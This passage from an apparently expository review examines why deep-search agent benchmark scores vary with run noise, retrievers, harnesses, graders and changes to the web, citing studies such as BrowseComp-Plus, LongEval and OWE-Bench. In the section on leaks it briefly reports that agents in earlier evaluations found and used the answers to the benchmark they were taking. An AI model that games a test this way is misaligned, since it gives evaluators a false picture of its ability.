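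A buyer interested in one subject should therefore look at results on that subject, provided there are enough tasks. A general ranking requires a larger and more varied set of tasks.

### What predicts a repeatable order

On a fixed set of tasks, three things largely determine whether an order repeats: the true gap between the systems, the number of tasks, and how many of those tasks are borderline. A simplified model shows how they combine. Suppose each system has an even chance of success on a share s of the N tasks, and its results on the rest never change. Then

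standard deviation of the difference between two single-run scores = √(s / 2N)

The table gives the chance that one run of each system puts the weaker one ahead.

| Tasks | Borderline share | True gap of 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 26% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50% | 34% | 16% | 2% |
| 500 | 20% | 8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 500 | 50% | 19% | 1% | under 0.1% |

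Two single-run tables differ from each other more often than either differs from the true order. If each has a 16% chance of being wrong, they will differ about 27% of the time.

Few real tasks are exact coin tosses, but the borderline share that would produce the same noise is twice the chance that two attempts at the same task get different marks. This share is about 45% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, about half for the pass marks in *AgentLens*, and well under 10% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld. Mustahsan and colleagues' results for GPT-5 with web search imply shares between about 22% and 38%, so the table covers a realistic range for search agents.

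Some direct evidence suggests that the same arithmetic applies to search as to coding. A run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 coding tasks corresponds to 2.7 points on 150 tasks. Turali and colleagues ran eight search harnesses on 150 questions, and the pooled standard deviation was also 2.7 points. The exact match is partly luck, since the share of borderline questions varies across models and harnesses, but it suggests that search on a frozen corpus is not unusually noisy.

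The number of tasks matters less when the systems' scores are far apart. Aggarwal and colleagues cut OSWorld from 295 tasks to 50. They looked for a subset that reproduced the full benchmark's ranking, and required a rank correlation of at least 0.95 for models not used to choose the subset. But the short and full versions used the same recorded attempts, so this correlation doesn't measure whether the ranking would repeat on a rerun. It is also weak evidence about configurations with nearly equal scores, such as the 15 in the leading group.

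These experiments are least informative about live search. A coding agent on SWE-bench Verified starts from the same saved project in every run, and the agents in the flight experiment had no network access except to their model. A search agent on the live web may get different results for the same query an hour later. The noise measured in coding and computer use is therefore a better estimate of the noise between repeated runs on a frozen corpus than between runs weeks apart on the open web.

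## Experiments that change the search tools, harness or grader

Rerunning a system shows how much its score varies when the evaluator changes nothing. Other experiments keep the model and the questions the same but change another part of the setup, such as the search engine. These changes can shift the score much more than rerunning does.

### A benchmark with a replaceable search engine

Live search engines make such experiments hard to control, so Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus around a fixed set of documents. Researchers can swap the retriever, the program that selects documents for a query, and keep everything else the same.

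BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues had to find pages that prove each answer. They gave OpenAI's o3 model all 1,266 questions with their answers and asked for a list of clues, each with a supporting web page. It gave no evidence for 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they could not download every page. Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005. They marked the passage that supported each clue and confirmed that the clues together led to the answer. If something was missing, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They approved 830 questions, and when they cross-checked samples of each other's work, they agreed more than 80% of the time on average.

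To add plausible wrong documents to the corpus as well, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and added pages that Google returned for them. The finished corpus has 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 76 distractors and 6.1 documents that support its clues, 2.9 of which contain the answer.

Chen and colleagues then ran the same models with two retrievers. BM25 is a classic formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is a neural network that converts queries and documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and selects the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can therefore match texts that share a meaning but no words. Both retrievers returned the opening 512 tokens of the top five documents. These are the 2025 results for the eight stronger models:

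| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with embeddings | Gain in points | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 14.2 | 19.5 → 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 9.6 | 7.4 → 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% | 17.5 | 10.6 → 9.8 |
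| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% | 22.4 | 10.0 → 9.0 |

Every model answered more questions correctly with the embedding retriever, and did so with one or two fewer searches per question.

### Main effects and interactions

The average gain across these models, called the main effect of the retriever, is 16.7 points. If every model had gained exactly that much, the ranking would be the same with either retriever.

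An interaction is the part of the score change that differs from model to model, and only an interaction can alter a ranking. The top three models all gained 14.2 points, so there was almost no interaction among them and the gaps between them stayed the same. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 9.6 points and fell from fourth place to eighth, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained 22.4 and rose from eighth to fourth.

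*Harness-Bench*, a comparison of agent harnesses across models, gives the usual way to calculate an interaction (*Harness-Bench* (2026) applies it to harnesses, but it works equally well for retrievers):

interaction = score − model's average − tool's average + overall average

The four scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 with the two retrievers average 24.7%. Gemini averages 23.9% over the two retrievers, and BM25 averages 16.7% over the two models. Gemini's 19.0% with BM25 is 3.2 points higher than expected from these averages, and its score with the embedding retriever is 3.2 points lower. Sonnet shows the opposite pattern. Sonnet is only 1.7 points better on average, so the interaction is large enough to put Gemini ahead with BM25. A small enough interaction would have changed the gap between the two models but not their order.

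These figures depend on which other systems are in the table. When *Harness-Bench* left out one model, the interaction between another model and the Goose harness fell from +4.6 points to +1.9.

Run noise can also look like an interaction between model and tool, because a model may have had a lucky run with one of the tools. Luck is an unlikely explanation for Gemini and Sonnet, whose gains differ by 12.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.9 even without pairing. That difference is convincing even for the most extreme of 28 pairs. Luck could easily explain some of the other reversals, because the bottom four models with BM25 are within 1.2 points of each other.

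### How much the settings matter

The comparison between BM25 and embeddings turned out to depend on how well BM25 was set up. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave GPT-5 a new harness and raised its BM25 score from 58.3% to 74.6%. That is slightly above the 73.0% that GPT-5 had reached in 2025 with the embedding retriever. (All three figures come from Hsu and colleagues' own grader.)

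They changed several things at once. Their search tool collects up to 1,000 documents, shows the model excerpts from the top five and lets it page through the rest, and another tool opens documents in full. They also adjusted two numbers in the BM25 formula, which control how much credit a document gets for repeating a query word and how much its score is corrected for length. The usual values suit short passages, but the documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words.

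Adjusting those two numbers alone raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on 100 questions from 64% to 82%, about as much as the models of 2025 gained on average from replacing BM25 altogether. Hsu and colleagues chose the values using questions from the same benchmark, which may have inflated the result slightly. Changing the stopping rule had less effect. Accuracy was 82% with a limit of five minutes per question, 83% with an hour and 76% with a limit of 100 steps, but 100 questions are too few to distinguish these scores with confidence.

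With GPT-5.5, the same harness reached the 83.1% that Hamidi Rad and colleagues later raised to 90.5%. The best score in 2025 was 70.1%.

Two 2026 results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro differ by 26.3 percentage points, although both studies used BM25, the same 830 questions and the same English documents. Hsu and colleagues report 71.4%, while Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research*, report 45.1%. The harness and the grader differed, and probably the BM25 settings did too. A table that listed only the model, the benchmark and the retriever would not show these differences.

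The size of the corpus also matters. Chen and colleagues added millions of ordinary web pages to it and reran two weak models. For Qwen3-32B, embeddings' lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They conclude that the larger corpus does not change their findings, which is true of the order of the retrievers but not of the size of the effect. They also describe the new corpus as roughly ten times larger, but its 9.8 million documents are nearly 100 times the original number. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) criticise the original corpus as too small to represent real search.

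### When the best ranker depends on how documents are opened

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, compared BM25, embeddings and a combination of the two. They used BrowseComp-Plus and two sets of questions about Wikipedia, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In one version the agent opened whole pages, and in another it opened only the sections it chose. In a third, called Sieve, the agent also wrote a Boolean query to filter the documents before the ranker ordered them. Such a query might require "heatwave plan" in the title and a date after 2020. The same model produced these scores on BrowseComp-Plus:

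| What the agent opens | BM25 | Embeddings | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pages | 34.7% | 36.5% | 33.7% |
| Sections | 30.6% | 30.1% | 34.9% |
| Sections, after a Boolean filter | 33.6% | 34.6% | 37.2% |

The combined ranker came last when the agent opened whole pages and first when it opened sections. On both Wikipedia sets, BM25 was the best choice for whole pages.

Many of these gaps are small. The standard error of a difference between two scores in the table is about 2.3 points without pairing. HotpotQA gives firmer evidence because it has more than 7,000 questions. With whole pages, the combined ranker scored 3.5 points lower than BM25 on HotpotQA, but with the Boolean filter it scored 0.8 points higher.

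The Boolean filter behaved much more like a main effect. Adding it to an agent that opened sections raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.1 points for every ranker on every set of questions. The filter's benefit was therefore fairly general in this experiment, while the best ranker depends on the rest of the system.

### Finding evidence and using it

A deep-search system may fail because it never finds the evidence or because it misreads what it finds. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, so that it didn't have to search. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the embedding retriever. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83.3% and 10.4%.

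Lu and colleagues used this test to find out why search gets worse across languages. They kept the questions in English and assigned each one a language for its supporting documents. There were twelve languages, including English, and GPT-5.4 translated the documents for the other eleven. They then measured evidence recall, the share of supporting documents that appeared anywhere in the agent's search results. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with the embedding retriever. High-resource languages are those with plenty of text for training models, here Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. The low-resource languages are Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

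| Language of the evidence | Evidence recall | Accuracy when searching | Accuracy with evidence supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (70 questions) | 49.2% | 42.9% | 92.9% |
| High-resource (484) | 28.5% | 18.4% | 89.7% |
| Low-resource (276) | 18.0% | 10.9% | 87.3% |

The agent was 7.5 points less accurate in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones when it had to search, but only 2.4 points less accurate when it was given the evidence. Most of the disadvantage therefore arose before the model had the right documents. Translation also made reading somewhat harder. With supplied evidence, accuracy over all 830 questions was 93.9% for the English originals and 89.2% for the translated set.

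The number of questions makes the difference between the two language groups look more certain than it is. Each question appeared in only one language, so the groups contain different questions, and results varied a lot between languages in the same group. Evidence recall in Japanese was 12.3%, lower than in any of the four low-resource languages. If each language counts as one observation, the 10.5-point gap in recall between the groups has a standard error of about 4.6 points.

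The model, as well as the retriever, can cause failures before the reading stage. With the same retriever and the same translated documents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached an evidence recall of 53.8%, twice the 26.7% of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It made about twice as many searches and may have written better queries. Deciding what to search for takes reasoning, and so does recognising a misleading page, which a model given only the supporting documents doesn't have to do. The supplied-evidence test therefore separates finding evidence from reading it, but doesn't separate the search tool's effect from the model's.

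### Swapping commercial search services

Evaluators can't freeze a commercial search API, but they can compare several on the same questions within a short time. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) ran the same GPT-5.4 agent with Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl in a single morning. On 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions, the agent got 25, 25 and 26 right. This doesn't prove that the services are equally good, because the paired interval for the difference between Brave and Tavily runs from −9 to +9 questions.

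Ten questions were answered correctly with all three services, and 44 with at least one. Selvam and Ghosh write that the choice of provider "changes *which* questions are solved", but run noise does too. Their counts imply that, on average, the marks for any two services differed on about 23% of the questions. In Mustahsan and colleagues' experiments, the marks for two attempts with nothing changed differed on 9% to 19%. Without a second run of each service, nobody can tell how much of the 23% came from the services.

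The evidence that the services supplied different material is stronger. Brave's search results contained enough to answer 30 questions before the agent opened any page, compared with 16 for each of the other services. The paired interval for its lead over Tavily runs from 4 to 24 questions. Brave also returned much more text, so this lead doesn't show that it ranked pages better. The extra material didn't produce more correct answers.

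An earlier experiment found a bigger difference in accuracy. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) reports 57.0% on GAIA with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. The paper attributes much of Tavily's lead to a short answer that Tavily generates for each query from all the results. Selvam and Ghosh turned this feature off and saw no lead, which fits the explanation, though they used a different model and different questions. The lead could also be due to chance. Tavily beat Brave by 12 of GAIA's 165 questions, or 7.3 points, with an unpaired standard error of 5.4 points.

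Neither experiment can show whether the effect of a change depends on the agent, because each used only one agent. On K-BrowseComp, Lee and colleagues found that changing the search provider lowered one model's accuracy and raised another's, as did doubling the limit on searches.

### Swapping the harness

Switching harnesses can change a score by more than most gaps between models. Turali and colleagues ran the same model in eight harnesses, and it got between 44 and 109 of 150 answers right. *Mingbird* (2026) cites Starace's GAIA experiment with five models and three harnesses, in which one model's score differed by up to 28 points depending on the harness.

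Adding a single tool can help some models more than others. When Chen and colleagues let models open whole documents in BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 10.4% to 11.7%. The tool could help Qwen3-32B less because it opened only about one document for every four questions, while GPT-4.1 opened almost two per question.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether agents follow banking rules, running four models in five harnesses with 156 cases for each combination. Averaged over the models, the harnesses scored between 87.3% and 92.1%, a modest difference. But the model qwen3.8-flash-next came first in a harness that added a reviewer (93.6%) and last in one where it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The overall test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

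*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 configurations of models and harnesses on three benchmarks. The best harness for each of the Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed with the benchmark, but Kimi did best in the openJiuwen harness on all three. Some pairings may therefore be good in general, but a reader can't assume so from one benchmark.

Experiments of this kind need a rerun of the same harness for comparison, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that harness studies have lacked one. On the paper's own set of difficult tasks, no harness led consistently, but one beat another by 14 points over two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The paper also cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Some harness effects may therefore reflect how carefully the evaluator installed the harness more than how it was designed.

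### Swapping the grader

Hsu and colleagues provide an unusually clean test of the grader. They took the recorded answers from four of the 2025 runs and marked them again with GPT-5.3-Codex instead of GPT-4.1. Only the grader changed:

| 2025 run | Original grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| o3, BM25 | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5, BM25 | 55.9% | 58.3% |
| o3, embeddings | 63.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5, embeddings | 70.1% | 73.0% |

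The new grader scored every run 1.5 to 2.9 points higher, and the order stayed the same. This is mostly a main effect, which does no harm within one table but can mislead anyone who compares tables that used different graders. A new system that scored 72% with the new grader would seem to beat GPT-5's published 70.1%, but it would trail GPT-5's regraded 73.0%.

That risk is real for BrowseComp-Plus, because papers on it have used at least seven grading models. These include GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, and Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses GPT-4o. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 and covers only 100 of the questions. According to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), the official procedure now specifies Qwen3-32B.

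A grader could change a ranking by treating some systems' answers more strictly than others'. Exact matching, for example, penalises any system that words a correct answer differently from the key. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment, exact matching rejected 11 answers that a person later accepted, out of 76 correct answers. If most of those 11 had come from one service, exact matching would have put that service well behind.

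### Whether a score can belong to a model

In *Bathys*, Chen and colleagues attribute a score to the model and harness together. They therefore consider comparisons meaningful only when the search tools, the grader and everything else around the model stay the same.

Most of the main table in the Bathys paper doesn't compare models under the same procedure, because most rival scores come from official reports that used other procedures. The paper's comparisons between stages of training do keep the procedure the same. On a fixed set of 200 BrowseComp questions, with the same harness, tools and budget, the larger Bathys model scored 66.5% before its last stage of training and 75.5% after it.

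They are right about what a score measures, but people still have good reasons to compare models. A company with a working search product may want to know whether to replace the model inside it, and no published table will include its private harness. Researchers who train models need to know whether the training helped. Nobody can test every combination of model and harness, so these people have to generalise from the harnesses already tested.

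*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that the effects of different models spanned 45 points across its benchmarks and those of different harnesses only 9, a ratio of 5.2. However, its equation gives each model and each harness a single effect and leaves out interactions, so a harness that helped one model by ten points and hurt another by ten could appear to have no effect. *MedicalHarness* (2026) avoids this by counting the interaction as part of the harness's share of the variation. The 5.2 ratio also depends on which systems are compared, since adding one very weak model would widen the range for models.

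A claim that one model is better than another is therefore most credible when the order holds in several setups. GPT-5 beat o3 by 6.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus with either retriever, so it is reasonable to expect GPT-5 to lead with a third. Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 is better depends on the retriever.

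## How scores depend on the date and state of the web

When evaluators test systems on the live web, the search tool changes over time, even if they don't intend it to. Two runs of the same questions at different times use different pages and a different search index, and sometimes a different model.

### What changes between two dates

The material that agents retrieve often changes, at least in its details. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call outside services such as databases and search tools, tests this by replaying 246 recorded sequences of calls on the live services, with no model involved. Of the 938 calls that completed, 67% returned a different result than before. Only 0.4% had clearly broken, although another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. Services for software developers returned the same result 90% of the time, but scholarly and government sources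 with ranked search results did so only 19% to 25% of the time. Deep-search systems depend on ranked results, so the lower figures are probably more relevant to them. A changed result doesn't always change the answer, though, because a results page may gain new links and still include the one the system needs.

Evidence can also move. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares copies from October 2024 and October 2025 of the documents behind a benchmark about the software library LangChain. Over that year, the main LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and the number of its documents that supported an answer fell from 2,000 to 921. The total number of supporting documents across all the repositories hardly changed (about 3,900 and 3,700), because other repositories held more of them than before. A system that runs a new search may find the evidence in its new location, but a stored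 list of correct pages would be badly out of date.

Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, put 15 prompts to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity in June 2026 and recorded the links cited in each answer. For the three products with data on both 5 and 6 June, the average turnover was 67%. Turnover is the share of all links on the two days' lists that appeared on only one of them. Two lists of ten links that share five have a turnover of 67%, so roughly half the links were new the next day. Different products' lists overlapped by less than 1% on average, even for the same prompt on the same day.

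Tannenbaum calls a live citation result "a draw from a changing system", which seems right, but the 67% doesn't measure how much of the change came from the date. The data contain only one run per prompt per day, and Zhai and colleagues found that citations differ between runs even when the search service hardly changes. The collection method may also have changed, since the results for 4 and 5 June were exact duplicates. All 15 prompts were about software for tracking visibility in AI search, which Tannenbaum's company sells, so results may differ for other subjects.

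Websites also block automated visitors. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, expects anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs to become more restrictive, and *ScholarGym* (2026) cites work that traced many evaluation failures to such blocks and to page timeouts. The effect can differ greatly between services. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected AI summaries from three search engines between January and March 2026. For Sogou, 3,711 of 12,165 summaries were missing or unavailable, compared with 40 for Baidu and 6 for Bing. They calculated accuracy only on the available summaries. Counting missing summaries as wrong would have made Sogou's score much lower and dependent on how many were missing during those months.

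Leaked answers also push scores up, and leaks tend to accumulate. Once somebody posts the footbridge question online with its answer, a system can succeed by searching for the question itself. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evaluations in which agents found the answers to the benchmark they were taking.

Companies also update commercial systems without announcing every change, and search engines adjust their results to the user's location. Both changes are harder to see from outside, and none of the studies discussed here measures how much either affects a deep-search score.

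### Running a benchmark again later

None of the studies discussed here ran the same system on the same deep-search benchmark weeks or months apart, which would give the most direct evidence of how scores depend on the date and state of the web.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the date of grading affects scores on *EverydayBench*, a benchmark of 77 everyday tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. Its grader checks an agent's claims against the live version of the pages that the agent cites. When they graded one fixed set of outputs three times, the average score was 69.0% at first, 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30 days. They also ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each run promptly. These scores showed no systematic decline, and the changes were small compared with the gaps between the agents.

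The two results are consistent because a price that an agent quoted correctly in October may be wrong in November, so the old answer loses points, while an agent that repeats the task in November reads the new price. The fall from 69% to 61% therefore measures how fast answers go out of date, not a decline in the agents' abilities or the usefulness of the web. This effect can also distort comparisons between systems, since grading one system's outputs immediately and another's 20 days later would have given the first an advantage of about six points.

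The steady scores in the fresh runs are mildly reassuring for deep search, but three agents and 77 tasks are probably too few to rule out a shift of a couple of points. The tasks also differ from BrowseComp's, because an everyday task usually has many acceptable outcomes and usable sources, while a question like the footbridge one may depend on a single page.

Grades can also depend on the date outside shopping and travel. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, scores responses partly on how much they add to public knowledge. Its grader extracts up to ten technical claims from each response, runs a live web search for each claim, and judges how easily anyone could find that claim. The same stored response could get a lower risk score next year just because more of its content has become public.

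### The snapshot term

The error formula given earlier has no place for a change that moves many questions at once. Adding one gives

variance of the average score = (variance of question means + average run variance) / n + snapshot variance

The snapshot variance measures how much the system's average score on all questions of this kind shifts from one snapshot to another. It includes only changes that affect many questions together, such as an outage, a new ranking formula or a new model version, because these don't average out. If a page needed for one question disappears and a page for another becomes easier to find, the two changes tend to cancel, and the ordinary standard error already covers them.

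Suppose the shift has a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure, since nobody seems to have measured it for deep search). System B has a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator runs every question once in the same week:

| Questions | Standard error within one snapshot | Standard error across snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 3.8 points |
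| 1,266 | 1.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 points |

The snapshot adds little to the error on 100 questions, where the choice of questions and run noise dominate, but it is the main source of error on a benchmark the size of BrowseComp. There, the ordinary 95% interval extends 2.5 points to each side, while an interval that also covered other dates would extend 6.4 points. Repeating all the questions in the same week would not reduce this error, because every repeat uses the same snapshot, which shifts the score by the same amount each time.

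Spreading the questions over several dates does reduce the error. If the evaluator runs 100 different questions on each of four dates, far enough apart for the shifts to be unrelated, the snapshot variance also falls to a quarter. The standard error for the 400 questions is then 2.7 points, compared with 3.8 if they are all run on one date.

Whether the error bar should include the extra term depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to know B's accuracy that week can leave it out, but it matters when comparing the score with one from last spring or expecting it to hold next spring. The formula also treats shifts as random movements around a stable average, which may be too optimistic an assumption. Leaked answers steadily raise scores, an answer key that goes out of date lowers them, and averaging over several dates doesn't remove these trends.

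An evaluator could estimate the snapshot variance by running the benchmark several times on each of several dates and checking whether scores vary more between dates than within them. Tannenbaum proposes much the same design for citations, with every prompt run several times a day. One rerun of a small benchmark would reveal little. If 30% of the questions are borderline, in the sense used earlier for coding tasks, the difference between two runs of 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3.9 points from run noise alone. Two snapshot shifts of the assumed size would add 4.2 points, so the evaluator could hardly distinguish them from run noise. On 1,266 questions, the run noise falls to 1.1 points, and a shift of several points would be obvious.

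### Testing systems side by side

Much of a snapshot's effect cancels when two systems run at the same time. Each system's shift has two parts:

A's shift = shared shift + A's own reaction

B's shift = shared shift + B's own reaction

Subtracting B's score from A's removes the effect of web changes that both systems share, but leaves any difference in how the changes affect each system. If the local-history website goes offline, neither system can answer the footbridge question any more, and the gap between their scores stays the same. If the search engine starts to return longer excerpts, a system that answers from excerpts may improve while one that opens every page may not, so the gap may change. Swapping the retriever in BrowseComp-Plus helped some models much more than others, so such differences can be large.

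In the running example, the 3-point shift has a variance of 9. Suppose that 8 of this is shared and that each system's own reaction has a variance of 1. With a correlation of 0.5 between their marks, the standard error of A's lead is then:

| Design | 100 questions | 1,266 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No snapshot effect | 4.7 points | 1.3 points |
| Both systems on the same date | 4.9 points | 1.9 points |
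| Each system on a different date | 6.3 points | 4.4 points |

On the larger benchmark, testing on different dates more than doubles the standard error. This is a good reason to distrust small gaps in tables that copy rival scores from official reports, because the rivals were probably tested months earlier. Selvam and Ghosh's comparison was well designed in this respect because it tested three search services within a single morning. Ideally, an evaluator sends each question to all the systems at about the same time, so that a brief outage doesn't affect only one system.

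### How far rankings held on a changing web

The best evidence on how systems themselves react to a changing web comes from an older field, the evaluation of search engines. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise in which research teams built search systems with data from June 2022 to February 2023 and ran them on six later monthly snapshots. The French search engine Qwant supplied the pages, the users' queries and the clicks that determined which pages counted as relevant. The score, nDCG@10, is 1 when the first ten results are the best possible, and it gives more weight to relevant pages near the top. The systems return a ranked list of documents, with no agent to read them.

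| System | March 2023 | May 2023 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| run1, from the team RACOON | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 |
| Baseline that promotes previously clicked pages | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 |
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 |
| Plain BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 |

All but one of the 44 systems in the full results scored lower in August than in March, which suggests a large shared shift. The queries and clicks also changed each month, so the web isn't solely responsible. The size of the drop varied. RACOON's system lost a third of its score and fell from first place to third, while RISE lost 22% and BM25 lost 10%.

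RACOON's system and the baseline both used relevance data from earlier months. A likely explanation for their steep falls is that old clicks become a poorer guide as pages and queries change. Cancellieri and colleagues, however, suggest that historical data helped keep the baseline stable. They base this on standardized scores, which compare each system with the others on the same queries. The baseline had the highest standardized score in August.

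The overall ranking changed little. Kendall's tau with the March ranking was 0.930 in May and 0.893 in August. Ignoring ties, about 3.5% of the pairs of systems had swapped places by May and about 5% by August. Many pairs of systems were never close, since the August scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.38. In August, the March table was still a reliable guide to which systems were good, but not to which was best.

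Rankings were much less stable on a second task, on scientific papers. Tau between a snapshot from late 2024 and one from January 2025 was only 0.50, so a quarter of the system pairs changed order. The three systems that led in January, all versions of BM25, had scored about 0.10 on the earlier snapshot, where the leaders scored 0.16. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of queries, because the earlier test used only 99 and the January test used 492 different ones.

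LongEval also offers a way to compare results from different dates. Alongside the raw scores, Cancellieri and colleagues report each system's advantage over BM25 on the same snapshot. RACOON's system scored 94% higher than BM25 in March and 45% higher in August, while RISE's advantage fell from 73% to 50%. A deep-search evaluator could do the same by keeping one open model in an unchanged harness and running it beside every new system. If the old system's score drops by four points, the web, the search tool or run noise must be the cause. The old system's scores can't correct for how a new system reacts to changes in the web or search tool, but they would reveal a large shift that affects both.

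### Reports that nobody can collect again

Commercial products make later comparisons especially hard. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, compared the research products of OpenAI, Perplexity, Google (Gemini) and Qwen. They collected one report per product for each of 100 queries between August and early September. For all except Qwen, they typed the queries into the product's website and downloaded the reports by hand. GPT-4o then graded the reports. On a scale from 0 to 4, overall quality averaged 3.54 for Qwen, 3.28 for OpenAI, 3.07 for Perplexity and 2.93 for Gemini.

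Fan and colleagues warn that these systems are continuously updated. Another team could put the same 100 queries to the four products today and regrade the 100 Qwen reports, which are public, but it could not restore the products, or the pages they searched, to their state that August. If OpenAI came out ahead, the change might be due to a new model, a new search index, different pages or random variation between runs. The original study collected only one report per query, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would have varied within that same week.

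A smaller problem is that collection lasted several weeks. Unless the team alternated between products, an update or a change on the web during that time could have affected only some of them. There are also reasons unrelated to dates to treat Qwen's lead with caution. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and they adjusted the grading prompts until the grader agreed with experts on reports that Qwen had written.

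### The case for freezing the web

Many researchers respond to these problems by removing the live web from their experiments. *ScholarGym*, which tests how well models gather scientific papers, argues for separating the effects of an agent's method from the effects of changes in its surroundings. *TimeWarp* notes that web changes important enough to study usually take a long time to develop, so measuring them live would require slow, repeated experiments. The correct answers may also change during that time.

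One way to freeze the web is to save the results of tool calls and replay them. *DynamicMCPBench* scores agents against saved records because live scoring would make a result depend on the date and on the subjects an agent's tasks happened to cover. But a saved record covers only what somebody anticipated. An agent that gets the right result with a tool missing from the list of accepted alternatives fails the task, so the paper treats its scores as lower bounds. A simple cache of search queries would work poorly for deep search, because agents write their own queries, often word them differently from run to run, and would get no results for a query that nobody had saved.

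A frozen corpus like the one in BrowseComp-Plus can handle any query, but it is tiny compared with the web. A dated snapshot of a commercial search index is much larger. Cole and colleagues use one, provided by the search company Exa, for *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks in which agents can search the web as it stood on 1 October 2026. A search returns up to ten results, and opening a page returns its stored text from that date or earlier. Every request includes the cutoff, but the agent doesn't see it.

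The snapshot was checked for later material in several ways. In tests of the service, none of 1,100 items created after a cutoff appeared. In a broader audit, 3 of 300 search sessions for research papers and 1 of 300 for code libraries returned content that was too new or could not be dated.

Another check used 150 questions from the prediction market Polymarket whose outcomes were already known. A model answered them using the snapshot as its source. If news from after the cutoff had leaked in, the model should have beaten the market's price on the cutoff date, but it only matched that price. When the researchers replaced the snapshot with an ordinary filter on publication date, the model beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts. Such a filter lets later content through, for example when a site updates an old article without changing its date.

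The snapshot still doesn't recreate a search made on 1 October. In a test with matched pairs, it slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search does. The pages are old, but their ranking seems to reflect what people have since found important. For the footbridge question, the stored local-history page might be unchanged since that day, yet appear third in the results because a popular article has since linked to it. Two evaluations that use the same snapshot months apart could therefore get different results. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that their snapshot standardizes access but doesn't control search rankings.

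The snapshot did help against leaks. It predates the release of the tasks, so agents that searched for the benchmark's solutions found nothing. The release terms require any later evaluation with search to use a snapshot from before that date. However, *OWE-Bench* can't show how well this approach preserves a deep-search score, because its tasks hardly depend on searching. Web access made no measurable difference on average when five models attempted all 26 tasks with and without it.

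### The case for testing live

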